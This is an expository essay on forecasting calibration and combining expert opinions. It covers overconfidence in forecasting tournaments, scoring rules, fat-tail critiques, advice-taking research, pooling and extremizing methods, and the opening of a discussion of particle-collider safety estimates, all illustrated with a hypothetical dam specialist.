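Moore and colleagues measured a person's confidence as the probability they gave to the outcome they thought most likely, so someone who gave an event a 0% chance counted as 100% confident that it would not happen. Confidence averaged 65.4%, and the favoured outcome happened 63.3% of the time. This gap of 2.1 points is small compared with the 9 points that an earlier review found across studies of overconfidence.

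The forecasters did worse at the top of the scale. Forecasts made with 95% confidence came true 90% of the time, which is odds of 9 to 1 rather than the 19 to 1 that 95% implies. Forecasts made with complete certainty, 7.8% of the total, came true only 84% of the time, or odds of about 5 to 1, although certainty implies infinite odds. On average, these forecasts were wrong more often than those made with 95% confidence.

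About 6,200 of the roughly 38,600 certain forecasts failed. This is less evidence than it appears to be, because so many people answered the same 344 questions. A single surprising election could produce hundreds of these failures at once. The 84% success rate could therefore have been noticeably higher or lower with a different set of questions.

Most of the errors came soon after a question opened. Forecasts above 95% were generally no more accurate than forecasts of 86–95%, and the early ones were especially inaccurate. Moore and colleagues compare these early forecasts to a batter swinging for a home run. Certainty is easier to justify near the closing date. If a question asks whether a government will fall by 30 September and it is still standing on the 29th, "no" is a safe answer that takes little insight. The dam specialist is near the start of a question that stays open for twenty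 years, so her forecast is more like the early ones.

### What training and teams changed

The project randomly assigned people to work alone or in online teams of about 15, and to receive an hour of training or none. The training taught them to look for base rates, average several opinions, use statistical models where they could, and watch for overconfidence and excessive caution. Teams received advice on giving reasons and criticising one another's forecasts.

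| Group | Confidence | Correct | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 |
| Alone, trained | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 |
| Team, untrained | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 |
| Team, trained | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 |

Training helped mainly by making people less confident, while working in teams helped mainly by making them more accurate. The effect of one hour of training lasted the whole forecasting year. Yet accuracy still fell near 100% in all four groups, so neither training nor teams removed the failures at the extreme.

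The teams' success is some evidence that forecasters gain from hearing critics. Earlier research had led Moore and colleagues to expect that groups might make overconfidence worse, as they do when members suppress dissent to get along. They suspect that their teams avoided this because the members were not friends or colleagues and their only goal was accuracy. A specialist gets less help from discussing her forecast only with people whose careers depend on the same theory.

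Forecasters who rated themselves as more expert on a question were not reliably better calibrated on it. Calibration also did not improve with additional years in the tournament, which makes it hard to say what the feedback contributed. Moore and colleagues excluded the project's "superforecasters", the people it picked for their top accuracy, so the 84% applies to capable volunteers, not the best forecasters. It also applies only to individuals' forecasts. The average of many people's forecasts can instead be too cautious, so some researchers "extremize" such averages by pushing them away from 50%.

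### The price of saying 100%

If a forecaster gives an event probability f, and events of that kind happen with frequency p, her expected Brier score is p(1−p) + (f−p)². The first term is uncertainty she can't remove without better information, and the second is the penalty for stating a probability other than p.

With p at 84%, the first part is 0.134, and a forecaster who says 84% scores exactly that. Saying 100% adds 0.16², or about 0.026, which brings the score to 0.160 and makes it 19% worse. Saying 95% when the frequency is 90% adds only 0.0025 to a score of 0.09.

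The logarithmic score penalizes false certainty much more than the Brier score does. A forecaster's penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability she gave to what actually happened. If she says 99% and the event fails to happen, her penalty is −ln(0.01), or about 4.6. If she said 100%, the penalty is infinite and no later success can repair her average. When the true frequency is 84%, forecasting 99% instead of 84% raises the expected penalty from 0.44 to 0.75, or by about 70%. The same exaggeration raises the expected Brier score by about 17%.

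A forecaster might try to avoid these penalties by saying "almost certain" instead of giving a number. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues tested how this would affect accuracy by rounding 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project into broad categories, such as the seven that US intelligence agencies use for verbal estimates. Rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate, and the loss did not come only from the extreme forecasts.

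Vague words also mislead the people who have to act on them. Friedman and colleagues recall that in 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave the Bay of Pigs invasion about a 30% chance of success, but told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance". Kennedy took this to mean that success was likely. A specialist who learns that her "certain" forecasts come true 84% of the time helps a minister more by saying "84%" than by replacing "certain" with a softer word.

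### What a tournament record cannot establish

IARPA wanted difficult questions, so it left out events that it thought had less than a 10% or more than a 90% chance of happening. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers explain in *False Dichotomy Alert* that a question is useless for comparing forecasters if virtually everyone will get it right. Their example is whether more than 100 million people will die in a nuclear war tomorrow.

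The certain forecasts in the tournament therefore all concerned events that the people setting the questions had judged to be open. Thousands of certain forecasts that the sun would rise the next day would have pushed the 84% up toward 100% without making anybody a better forecaster. So 84% is a poor guide to certainties in general, and a better, though still imperfect, guide to certainties that well-informed people dispute. If IARPA had asked the twelve engineers about the dam, it would have rejected the question as too easy.

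The number of questions also limits what a tournament can show about extreme forecasts. Suppose a forecaster wants to show that her 99% forecasts fail less than 1% of the time. If her true failure rate were exactly 1%, she would have about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of getting 300 independent forecasts right in a row. So she needs about 300 forecasts without a miss to rule out a 1% failure rate at the usual 5% significance level, or about 475 if she misses once. Showing a failure rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 forecasts without a miss.

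No one in the tournament could have come close to that last figure. The average forecaster answered 65 questions, and getting all 65 right at 99% confidence would have ruled out only failure rates above about 4.5%. Even someone who was nearly certain about all 344 questions and never wrong could barely have ruled out a failure rate above 1%.

A short record can show that a forecaster's 99% forecasts are overconfident, though confirming that they are well calibrated takes a very long one. If her 99% forecasts really failed one time in a hundred, she would have only about one chance in a thousand of missing three or more of her first 20.

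The Brier score also barely distinguishes between very low probabilities. If a disaster has a true probability of 1%, a forecaster who says 1% can expect a score of 0.0099, and one who says 0.01% can expect 0.0100, although she has understated the risk a hundredfold. Under the logarithmic score, her expected penalty would be about 65% higher than the accurate forecaster's. Even then, almost all of the difference comes from the rare occasions when the disaster happens.

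Forecasts of how large an event will be raise an additional difficulty. In *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025) cite a proof that no proper scoring rule can distinguish the true distribution of outcomes from every forecast that gets the most extreme outcomes wrong. They show that using several scoring rules together does not help. Instead, they propose checking directly whether, for example, rainfall totals exceed a high threshold as often as the forecasts imply, and whether they exceed it by as much as the forecasts imply. They applied such checks to forecasts of European rainfall, for which there are plenty of observations, but there is no comparable archive of civilisation-threatening disasters.

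### The dispute over fat tails

Some critics think these limits disqualify tournaments as a guide to disasters. *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo, 2020) criticises single-number forecasts for quantities such as pandemic deaths. A quantity has a fat tail when a few rare, very large values can dominate the total.

Pasquale Cirillo describes the statistical problem in *Forecasting* (2020) using a number α, the tail parameter. For very large sizes, the chance that an event exceeds size x falls roughly in proportion to 1/x^α. Doubling x cuts that chance to a quarter if α is 2 and to a half if α is 1. When α is 1, the fall in probability exactly offsets the increase in size, so events that kill between one and two million people contribute as much to the expected number of deaths as events that kill between two and four million, and so on upward. Unless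 something caps the size, the average is then infinite and past averages have no predictive value.

When α is between 1 and 2, the average exists, but sample averages approach it so slowly that there may never be enough data to estimate it. Cirillo warns that even a million observations can be no better than one. He cites risk analyst Nassim Taleb's cautious rule of thumb of treating anything with α up to 2.5 as unpredictable in practice. Cirillo gives earthquakes, floods, wars and pandemics as examples of fat-tailed phenomena.

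A yes-or-no forecast avoids part of this problem, because a forecaster can give the probability that a war will kill more than a million people without estimating an average. But a government deciding how much to spend on preventing wars also has to consider how large they might be. Someone could forecast outbreaks of war very well and still tell the government little about the expected number of deaths, most of which might come from one enormous war that has never happened.

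Tetlock and colleagues report that Taleb and his co-authors called the research on superforecasters a "masquerade" for using "sports-like" tournaments to estimate the chances of extreme events. Tetlock's group replies that the research was meant to help intelligence analysts with questions that events would soon settle, that it did so, and that it never aimed to estimate the chances of extreme events.

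They also argue that the two programmes deal with different parts of one problem. Anyone who issues warnings has to trade missed disasters against false alarms, and better forecasting allows the same share of threats to be caught with fewer false alarms. On curves they offer as a rough illustration, a superforecaster who wants to catch half of all real threats has to raise the alarm in 16% of the cases where there is no threat, and an ordinary forecaster in 31%. To catch 99% of threats, those rates rise to 90% and 96%. Taleb wants governments to accept many more false alarms when the whole system is at risk, which is a choice about which point on the curve to accept.

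The figures give Tetlock's side less support when a society is determined to miss almost nothing. The superforecaster's advantage then shrinks to 6 points, and both forecasters raise the alarm nearly all the time. But no society can act on every alarm. Taleb and his co-authors accept that some claims of risk are frivolous, and Tetlock and colleagues ask how anybody can identify those without judging how probable they are. Without a way to reject frivolous claims, anyone with a frightening enough story could block a technology such as genetically modified crops.

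Tetlock and colleagues concede that there are sound statistical reasons to expect their methods to help less as events become rarer, and that nobody knows where the benefit runs out. They also complain that Taleb applies a double standard, because he had praised Tetlock's earlier study for showing that political experts were badly calibrated. He could reply that the two findings need different amounts of evidence. A few hundred forecasts are enough to show that experts who claim certainty are often wrong, but too few to show that anyone can tell a risk of one in a thousand from one in ten thousand.

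Tournament results therefore give a minister a reason to distrust the dam specialist's 99% forecast, but they can't support an engineer who insists the risk is only 0.1%.

### Forecasts over 25 years

Most tournament questions close within a year. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, compares a small set of forecasts that Tetlock collected in 1988 and 1997 with what had happened by 2022. Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. They estimated the chance that various countries would declare themselves nuclear powers, with at least one verified test, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also estimated the chance that various borders would change through secession, force or negotiation.

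The researchers picked slow-changing subjects to give forecasters a fair chance. Over 25 years, 12% of the nuclear questions and 23% of the border questions ended in a change. The table compares people who had worked professionally on each subject with the rest.

| | Nuclear: specialists | Nuclear: others | Borders: specialists | Borders: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average Brier score | 0.034 | 0.057 | 0.097 | 0.092 |
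| Forecasts above 50% where no change came | 23% | 45% | 24% | 27% |
| Forecasts below 50% where change came | 2% | 4% | 9% | 10% |

Specialists forecast clearly better than the others on nuclear weapons, but no better on borders. Tetlock and colleagues had expected specialists to exaggerate the dangers that make their own work important. Both groups overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons, but specialists did so less. On borders, both groups' forecasts were too low on average.

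Tetlock and colleagues suggest that this is plausibly because building a bomb depends on well-understood engineering, whereas nobody has equally firm principles for predicting secessions. If so, claims to specialist knowledge deserve more weight where the subject has a tested theory behind it. The evidence is thin, though, because only India, Pakistan and North Korea crossed the nuclear threshold, and participants had about a minute per country. Sceptics can also argue that the specialists were lucky in the period. The specialists' advantage did survive when the researchers counted only those three countries as hard cases, and when they treated Iran as if it had also acquired a bomb.

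The study is of limited help in judging "impossible" forecasts because participants could again answer only in steps of a tenth, and the researchers told them to round any probability closer to zero than to 10% down to zero. An expert who considered a secession absurd and another who gave it a 4% chance would both have answered zero. As a result, 65% of all the answers were zeros.

In 1997 the participants also gave the probability that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 25 years. The nuclear specialists put it at 11% on average, and the others at 18%. Nobody used one, so the specialists scored better, though they would have scored worse if someone had. But the specialists had given this outcome an 89% chance and the others 82%, which is a likelihood ratio of only 1.09. That is less than half a deciban, well below what Good thought a person could notice, so after 25 years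 this part of the study had shown almost nothing about which group judged the risk correctly.

Disputes about larger probabilities can make faster progress if both sides say what they expect to happen in the meantime. If an event has probability f each year and the years are independent, Tetlock and colleagues calculate the chance that it happens at least once in T years as 1 − (1 − f)^T. A 1% annual risk therefore becomes a 63% risk over a century.

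For the dam, the formula converts the specialist's 99% over twenty years into an annual risk of about 21%, and her critics' 5% into about 0.26%. The chance that the dam is still standing after five years is 32% on her view and almost 99% on theirs. If it is still standing then, a minister who started out undecided should favour the critics by about 3 to 1, and if it is still standing after ten years, by about 10 to 1. The specialist may object that the risk is not constant, because the crack will need fifteen years to widen. In that case the dam's survival in the early years is only weak evidence against her, and she should use her theory to make an earlier prediction, such as how much water will be seeping through the foundations by next spring.

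## Taking advice and pooling forecasts: how far to move, and when the average is too cautious

The minister can't wait ten years to find out who is right about the dam, so the specialist has to decide now how far to move from 99% toward the engineers' 5%. Psychologists have measured how far people in her position move, and statisticians have proposed several rules for how far they should.

### How far people move

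In most of the experiments, a participant estimates a quantity, sees somebody else's estimate, and then gives a final answer. The "weight of advice" is the fraction of the gap between the first estimate and the advice that the participant crosses. It is 0 for someone who ignores the advice, 0.5 for someone who goes halfway, and 1 for someone who adopts it.

In three studies, Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, measured how much weight people give to advice, and in a fourth, how much they would pay for it. Participants gave an adviser's opinion less weight than their own. They also formed opinions of advisers quickly, and bad advice seemed to damage an adviser's reputation more easily than good advice improved it.

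A follow-up study, *Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004), shows how this caution reduces accuracy. Thirty students estimated the dates of 15 historical events. For each event, they then saw the estimate of another student, picked at random by a computer, and could change their answer. They earned a small bonus for every final answer that was more accurate than average. The advisers were about as accurate as the participants, but the average weight of advice was only 0.27, and 28 of the 30 averaged less than 0.5.

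In one sample question, a participant dates the opening of the Suez Canal to 1905 and the adviser says 1830. Moving 27% of the way toward the adviser's date would take the participant to 1885. The canal opened in 1869, so that estimate is 16 years too late, while the midpoint of the two dates would be off by less than two years.

Averaging seldom works that well. Across all the questions, participants' mean error fell from 56 years to 45 when they weighted the advice as they liked. Yaniv calculated that the best average weight, in hindsight, was 0.44. Raising every participant's weight by 0.17 to reach that average would have reduced the error by only another 3–6%, which could be due to chance.

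The gain is small because most of the benefit comes from the first part of the move. If two people are equally accurate and their errors are independent, moving 27% of the way toward the other's estimate removes 39% of the error variance (the average squared error, if neither is biased), and moving halfway removes 50%.

Those figures assume that people move by a similar amount each time, but often they don't. *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking* (Bednarik and Schultze, 2015) summarises four experiments that Jack Soll and Richard Larrick published in 2009. In close to half of all cases, participants either kept their own estimate or adopted the adviser's entirely. They averaged the two in only about 20%. Someone who ignores advice 40% of the time and otherwise goes halfway gives it an average weight of 0.3 but removes only 30% of the error variance, compared with 42%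 for someone who always moves 30% of the way.

Low weights are also common outside these experiments. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. People moved 32% of the way toward the advice when the adviser's description suggested it would be poor, 37% when the description was neutral, and 48%, slightly less than equal weight, when the description suggested it would be good.

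The usual explanation for why people underweight advice is that they know their own reasons but not the adviser's. *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* (Zonca, Giampino and colleagues, 2026) tested whether better information about the adviser would help. Across two experiments, 89 participants judged which way a cloud of dots was moving, stated their confidence, saw the judgment and confidence of an artificial adviser, and then decided again. The seven advisers differed in accuracy and in how well their confidence tracked it. In the second experiment, the researchers also described each adviser's abilities and the participant's own. Participants relied more on better advisers, but they still gave their own judgment and confidence more weight than the best possible use of the information required, and they fell furthest short of that best use when the adviser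 was good.

The dam specialist's expertise may make her discount the engineers even more. In Yaniv's second study, the better-informed half of the participants gave a weight of 0.33 to advice close to their own answer and 0.17 to advice far from it. The less-informed half weighted close and distant advice about equally. If the specialist gave the engineers' 5% a weight of 0.17, her forecast would drop to 83%.

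The better-informed participants were partly right to resist advice, since it reduced their errors by 6%, compared with 27% for the rest. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* adds that people bring to the laboratory habits from everyday life, where trusting too readily can be very harmful. An engineer paid by the dam owner, for example, has a motive to mislead that a fellow student in an experiment lacks.

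Disagreement is useful only if it carries information. In Yaniv's third study, a computer generated advice by shifting the participant's own answer up or down by a fixed number of years, so half of the advice pointed away from the truth. The mean error barely changed, falling from 66 years to 63. An engineer who would dispute any forecast the specialist made would help her about as little.

### Averaging, choosing and weighting

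The midpoint did well on the Suez question because one estimate was too late and the other too early, so the errors partly cancelled. *Intuitions About Combining Opinions* calls this bracketing. If both people had been too late, with guesses of 1905 and 1885, the midpoint would have missed by 26 years, the average of their separate errors. The midpoint's error is never larger than the average of the two individual errors, and it is smaller whenever the estimates bracket the truth. In that paper's experiments, people commonly expected the average to be no better than a typical judge.

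Averaging forecasts of a single event needs a different argument, because the outcome counts as 0 or 1 and two probabilities can't fall on opposite sides of it. Averaging still helps under the Brier score, which penalises large misses disproportionately. The average of 99% and 5% is 52%, which scores 0.23 if the dam bursts and 0.27 if it doesn't. The separate scores for 99% and 5% average 0.45 in the first case and 0.49 in the second. But the more accurate of the two forecasts would have scored almost zero alone, so a minister who could tell which one it was should not average.

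Bednarik and Schultze work out how much more accurate one judge must be before choosing that judge beats averaging the two. If their errors are unbiased and independent, the worse judge's error variance must be more than three times the better judge's, which makes a typical error about 1.7 times as large. Choosing compares better with averaging if the two share a bias, because averaging can't remove it.

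In theory, weighting each person's forecast in inverse proportion to their error variance is better than either. A critic whose error variance is three times the specialist's should get a weight of 25%. Even a far less accurate critic should get some weight, unless the specialist's error is zero.

To weight the two forecasts or choose between them, the forecaster must know how accurate she is compared with the critic. The table uses Bednarik and Schultze's formulas to show how much of her original error variance remains if she overestimates her relative accuracy by a factor of three.

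| Critic's error variance | Averaging | Weighting | Choosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of hers | 31% | 27% | 25% |
| Half of hers | 38% | 44% | 100% |
| Equal to hers | 50% | 63% | 100% |
| Four times hers | 125% | 88% | 100% |

A specialist who overrates herself this much keeps choosing her own forecast until the critic's variance is less than a third of hers. Averaging the two forecasts helps her when they are similarly accurate and makes her worse off only when hers is far more accurate.

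The minister may be better able than she is to combine the forecasts. *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved* reports that people often ignored advice when revising their own estimates but averaged when combining other people's, even though both groups had the same feedback about past accuracy. It also found that neither self-flattering beliefs nor better access to one's own reasons adequately explained the difference.

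### Combining 99% and 5%

The simplest pooling rule is a weighted average of the probabilities. Carvalho and Larson (2012), in *A Consensual Linear Opinion Pool*, write it as

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ,

where the weights add up to 1. With equal weights, 99% and 5% give 52%. This is also the result of splitting the difference under the equal weight view.

A different rule averages the log odds, which is the same as taking the geometric mean of the odds. For forecasts of 99% and 5%, the odds are 99 and 1/19, and their geometric mean is √(99 × 1/19), or about 2.28, a credence of 70%. The result is higher because 99% is further from 50% on the log-odds scale than 5% is.

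Each rule suits a different explanation of why the two figures differ. A minister who thinks that one figure is right, but has no idea which, should put the probability at 52%, because he gives equal weight to 99% and 5%. If he thinks instead that both sides have read the same evidence with random errors, and that each is as likely to overstate the odds tenfold as to understate them tenfold, the log-odds average is the natural choice.

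Log-odds pooling gives people more influence when they exaggerate. If the specialist said 99.9% instead of 99%, the linear average would hardly change, but the log-odds average would rise from 70% to 88%. If she said 100%, the log-odds average would be 100% whatever the engineers thought. The linear average has the opposite weakness, since differences between small probabilities hardly affect it. Averaging a forecast of 10% with one of 1 in 1,000 gives about 5%, and so does averaging it with one of 1 in a million.

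The rules also differ when new evidence arrives. Suppose both sides see a new survey that is ten times as probable if the dam is sound. With log odds, the minister gets 19% whether he pools the forecasts and then applies the survey, or lets each side update and then pools. With linear averages, he gets 10% if he pools first and 46% if he pools last. The survey also suggests that the engineers were the better judges, and pooling last with the old equal weights ignores this.

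The statistician Morris DeGroot proposed in 1974 that experts should keep averaging their opinions with one another's until they agree. If the specialist and an engineer each give the other's opinion a weight of 0.3, she moves to 71% and he moves to 33% in the first round, and they eventually agree on 52%. But if she gives his opinion a weight of only 0.1 while he still gives hers 0.3, they settle at about 76%. She gains influence by giving his opinion less weight, whether or not she is the better forecaster.

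Carvalho and Larson have each expert give most weight to the opinions nearest their own, and prove that the experts still converge. In their example, experts who start at 90%, 5% and 20% end at 32%, while a plain average would give 38%. This weighting reduces the outlier's influence, which helps if she is unreliable but does harm if she has evidence the others lack.

None of these averages can fall outside the range of the forecasts it combines. A more general approach is to treat a critic's opinion as evidence with its own likelihood ratio. Valsecchi (2018), in *Learning from Experts*, describes this as the Bayesian decision-theoretic approach, in which the listener treats an expert's stated probability like the result of an experiment. If competent engineers are ten times as likely to reject the specialist's argument when the dam is sound as when it is doomed, their rejection divides her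 odds by ten. Her forecast falls from 99% to 91%, as it did when an engineer showed her contrary drilling cores.

To justify that ratio, she has to ask how often such engineers would reject a true warning. For their rejection to cut her odds tenfold, they must reject fewer than one true warning in ten. If they would reject 95% of false warnings and 60% of true ones, their rejection multiplies her odds by only 0.63, and her probability stays above 98%. But she can't just assume they are this sceptical; she needs evidence of how they received earlier warnings that came true.

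If the two sides have independent evidence and started from the same base rate, the minister can calculate each side's likelihood ratio from its forecast and multiply the two ratios. If both sides started at 50%, her forecast of 99% (odds of 99 to 1) and the other side's forecast of 5% (odds of 1 to 19) combine to odds of about 5.2 to 1, or 84%.

| Assumption, treating the engineers as one critic | Result |
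|---|---|
| One figure is right, and nobody knows which | 52% |
| Both are noisy readings of the same evidence | 70% |
| They rest on independent evidence, starting from 50% | 84% |
| Their rejection has a likelihood ratio of 1 to 10 | 91% |

The third result depends heavily on the starting point. If everyone started from a base rate of 10%, an engineer at 5% has found evidence that only about halves the odds, and the combined forecast is 98%. If everyone started from 1%, his evidence has raised the odds about fivefold. It then supports the specialist's view, even though his forecast is far below hers, and the combined forecast is above 99%. The specialist should therefore ask a critic what base rate he started from before she treats his low forecast as disagreement.

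### Twenty critics who count as two

So far the dozen engineers have counted as one critic. If each of them independently supplied evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1 to 10, two would lower the specialist's probability to 50% and three would lower it to 9%. All twelve would lower her odds to about 1 to 10 billion, which is far too extreme for a dispute about rock. The engineers went to similar universities and read the same textbooks, so they are likely to make some of the same errors.

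Statisticians describe the overlap with a correlation ρ, which is 0 if the critics' errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. If n equally accurate critics have errors that each vary by σ², the error variance of their average is σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. Independent critics would give σ²/n. The group is therefore as informative as a smaller number of independent critics, given by

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

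| Critics | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 12 | 12 | 5.7 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 20 | 6.9 | 1.9 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 2.0 |

The effective number of critics cannot exceed 1/ρ. At a correlation of 0.5, twenty critics count as 1.9, and a thousand count as slightly less than two. A third engineer who comes from a different tradition and uses different instruments can add more than another thousand from the same tradition as the first two.

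*Utility and use of accuracy cues in social learning of crowd preferences* gives the standard rule, which is to move n/(n + 1) of the way toward the average of n others. Twelve independent engineers, each as reliable as the specialist, should get a combined weight of 92%. Moving that far on the log-odds scale would take her from 99% to 9%. If the engineers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the twelve count as about 1.8 independent people and get a weight of 65%, which takes her to 43%. This assumes her errors are unrelated to theirs.

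Nobody knows how correlated a dozen engineers' opinions are, and people are poor at guessing it. *Spurious Consensus and Opinion Revision* (Yaniv, Choshen-Hillel and Milyavsky, 2009) argues that people undervalue independent opinions that conflict with one another, and put some trust in agreement that arises only because the opinions are connected. They can end up more confident in their less accurate judgments. *Using advice from multiple sources to revise and improve judgments*, in which participants saw two, four or eight opinions at once, found that people also tend to discount opinions far from their own. A specialist with both habits would trust her former students and dismiss the engineers, even though the engineers' opinions are probably more informative.

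One remedy is to collect every forecast before anyone sees the others. It is harder to decide what to show people before they revise. Lukyanov (2026), in *Peer Feedback and Forecast Revision*, mathematically models two experts who care about their reputations. Each receives a private signal, reports it, receives a second signal, and reports again. An expert whose second signal contradicts her first may still repeat her original forecast, because standing by a forecast that turns out right makes her look competent. If she learns that a colleague agreed with her, she becomes more confident that her original forecast will turn out right, so she may leave the new evidence out of her final report.

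In the model, under certain conditions, accuracy is highest when the organiser reveals some agreements and withholds every disagreement until the expert has finished revising. The expert then takes silence as a hint that her colleague may have disagreed, which makes it easier for her to change her mind. With two colleagues, the organiser could tell her only when both agree with her. If she heard nothing, she would infer that at least one had disagreed, without knowing who.

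The gain is small. In Lukyanov's illustration, selective feedback produces about three more correct decisions per thousand than showing everything. In some cases selective feedback is the most accurate policy, but showing nothing is better once a missed disaster is nine times as bad as a false alarm, which is easily true of a dam. Nobody has tested the model's recommendation on real forecasters, and it assumes that experts care only or mostly about looking competent. Still, the model shows how hearing from her supporters may stop the specialist from reporting evidence against herself, a risk she could overlook.

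### When the average is too cautious

Averages have so far pulled the specialist away from 99%. But the average of many forecasts can also be too close to 50%.

Suppose two engineers start at 50%, and each finds separate evidence that raises their forecast to 80%. Each piece of evidence has a likelihood ratio of 4, so someone with both would have odds of 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, or about 94%. The average of the two forecasts is only 80%, because each engineer was rightly less certain without the other's evidence.

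Extremizing corrects for this by raising the pooled odds to a power a greater than 1:

p′ = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ).

If a is 2, then 80% becomes 94%, which is exactly right for the two engineers. If they had used the same evidence, a should be 1, which leaves the average unchanged. For a calibrated group whose members agree and started from 50%, a should be roughly the effective number of independent people in it. Twenty people at 80% with a correlation of 0.5 should therefore be pooled to about 93%, slightly less than the 94% for two people with separate evidence.

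In a 2014 paper, Jonathan Baron and colleagues described another reason for extremizing. Probabilities can't go above 100%, so random errors near the top of the scale pull an average down. Suppose the evidence warrants 95%, but half of a group overstates the odds fivefold and the other half understates them fivefold. The two halves will say 99% and 79%, which average to 89%. Averaging their log-odds instead gives 95%, which fixes this part of the problem but not the part caused by missing information.

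Ville Satopää and colleagues tested the method in 2014 on forecasts that more than 1,300 people made about 69 geopolitical events. They averaged the log odds and multiplied the average by a constant, which has the same effect as the power a. This was more accurate than several widely used ways of pooling. If a group averaged 80% on events that happen 94% of the time, its expected Brier score would be 0.076, and extremizing to 94% would reduce that by about a quarter, to 0.056.

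Researchers can choose *a* by checking which value would have worked best on earlier questions. This is reasonable for geopolitical tournaments, which produce hundreds of outcomes. Without such a record, as with the dam, any value of *a* is a guess about how much the forecasters' evidence overlaps.

### When extremizing backfires

A group that has talked at length needs less extremizing, or none. Once the two engineers have shown each other their evidence, both should be at 94%. Squaring the odds again would take them to 99.6% without any new evidence. The right value of a can therefore change within a day, once forecasters have discussed their first opinions.

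Extremizing can also fail because of overconfidence. In the Good Judgment Project, individuals' 95% forecasts came true 90% of the time. If a group's average is equally overconfident, squaring its odds turns 95% into 99.7%, which is even further from 90%. Extremizing works only when the caution added by averaging exceeds the individual forecasters' overconfidence.

The formula also pushes forecasts away from 50%, when it should push them away from the forecasters' starting point. If 95% of comparable dams fail, and two engineers start from that rate and each lower their forecast to 80% based on separate evidence, their combined evidence should lower the forecast further, to 46%. Extremizing from 50% would instead raise it to 94%.

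The most serious failure occurs when all the forecasters share a wrong starting point. Suppose one in ten comparable dams fails, but two engineers both assumed even odds because a famous textbook did. Each then found separate evidence of failure with a likelihood ratio of 4 and arrived at 80%. Combining their evidence with the right base rate gives odds of 1/9 × 16, or about 1.8, which is a probability of 64%. The average of 80% is already too high, and extremizing raises it to 94%.

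Extremizing magnifies shared bias as well as independent evidence. A mistake that triples everyone's odds leaves the extremized odds 9 times too high if the exponent a is 2, and 27 times too high if a is 3. Adding forecasters with the same bias doesn't help. Their random errors cancel, which makes the group look more united, but the shared error stays the same size.

This failure is also hard for the forecasters themselves to notice. Those who learned a subject from the same few people may disagree about details and take this as proof of independence, while sharing the assumption that matters most. Critics who start from a different reference class are useful for exposing such an assumption, even if they know less about the details. But they may share a bias of their own, such as a habit of assuming that dams don't burst because most haven't. Extremizing their 5% forecast by squaring the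 odds would magnify that bias too, lowering the forecast to 0.3%.

### What a lone forecaster can claim

An extreme forecast can be justified even if nobody in a group holds one, which is the reason for extremizing. If four people start at 50% and each reaches 80% using separate evidence, their combined evidence warrants a forecast above 99%. But if their errors have a correlation of 0.5, a group of any size counts as fewer than two independent forecasters, and people at 80% can't jointly warrant more than 94%.

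The specialist can't use this reasoning to defend her own 99%. Her figure should already contain all the evidence she has, so feeling sure of it gives her no extra evidence to multiply in. She could still have reached 99% properly if she has several independent lines of evidence, such as seepage readings, drilling cores and satellite measurements of movement in the wall. She can then list them with a likelihood ratio for each, and the engineers can check whether they are independent, which they wouldn't be if she had misread the geology in the same way each time.

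She can get a somewhat independent second estimate by imagining how someone who disagrees with her would answer. *Disagreeing Perspectives Enhance Inner-Crowd Wisdom for Difficult (but Not Easy) Questions*, published in 2025, compared second estimates made this way with second estimates made from people's own perspective. In the first experiment, a person's two estimates fell on opposite sides of the truth 36% of the time when the second took the disagreeing perspective, and 21% of the time when it didn't. The correlation between the two estimates was 0.33 with the disagreeing perspective and 0.74 without it. If her errors were correlated to the same degree, two estimates from her own perspective would be worth 1.15 independent estimates, and imagining the critic would raise this to 1.5. But in that experiment, the disagreeing perspective didn't make the averages more accurate overall, and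 the paper's title limits the improvement to difficult questions. Imagining an engineer's view also can't give her measurements she has never seen.

Agreement from outside can justify a more extreme forecast if it brings new evidence. If three teams each surveyed the foundations separately and moved from 50% to 80%, their findings together would justify a forecast of 98.5%. If all three had only read her survey and arrived at 80%, the justified forecast would be about 80%.

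## Collider safety: how the chance of a mistaken argument limits extreme probabilities

The dam specialist's 99% comes from a long argument about rock and seepage, and that argument could be wrong. Physicists faced the same problem when they calculated that a particle collider had less than one chance in many millions of destroying the Earth. Critics asked how far anyone could trust such a calculation.

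### Upper limits from the Moon and the stars

The dispute began with the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), a machine at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York that smashes gold nuclei together. In 1999 the physicist Frank Wilczek wrote in *Scientific American* that it might produce "strangelets", lumps of a hypothetical form of matter. The fear was that a strangelet would absorb the nuclei around it and keep growing until it had converted the whole planet. As *The Black Hole Case* (2009) recounts, Wilczek considered such a disaster "not plausible", but questions about the collider's safety spread through the media.

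Wilczek and three other physicists, including Jaffe and Busza, then reviewed the danger. Their paper, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, listed four conditions for a disaster. Strange matter would have to be stable in large amounts, small strangelets would have to last long enough to do harm, collisions between heavy nuclei would have to be able to create them, and they would have to carry a negative charge. Experts considered each condition unlikely.

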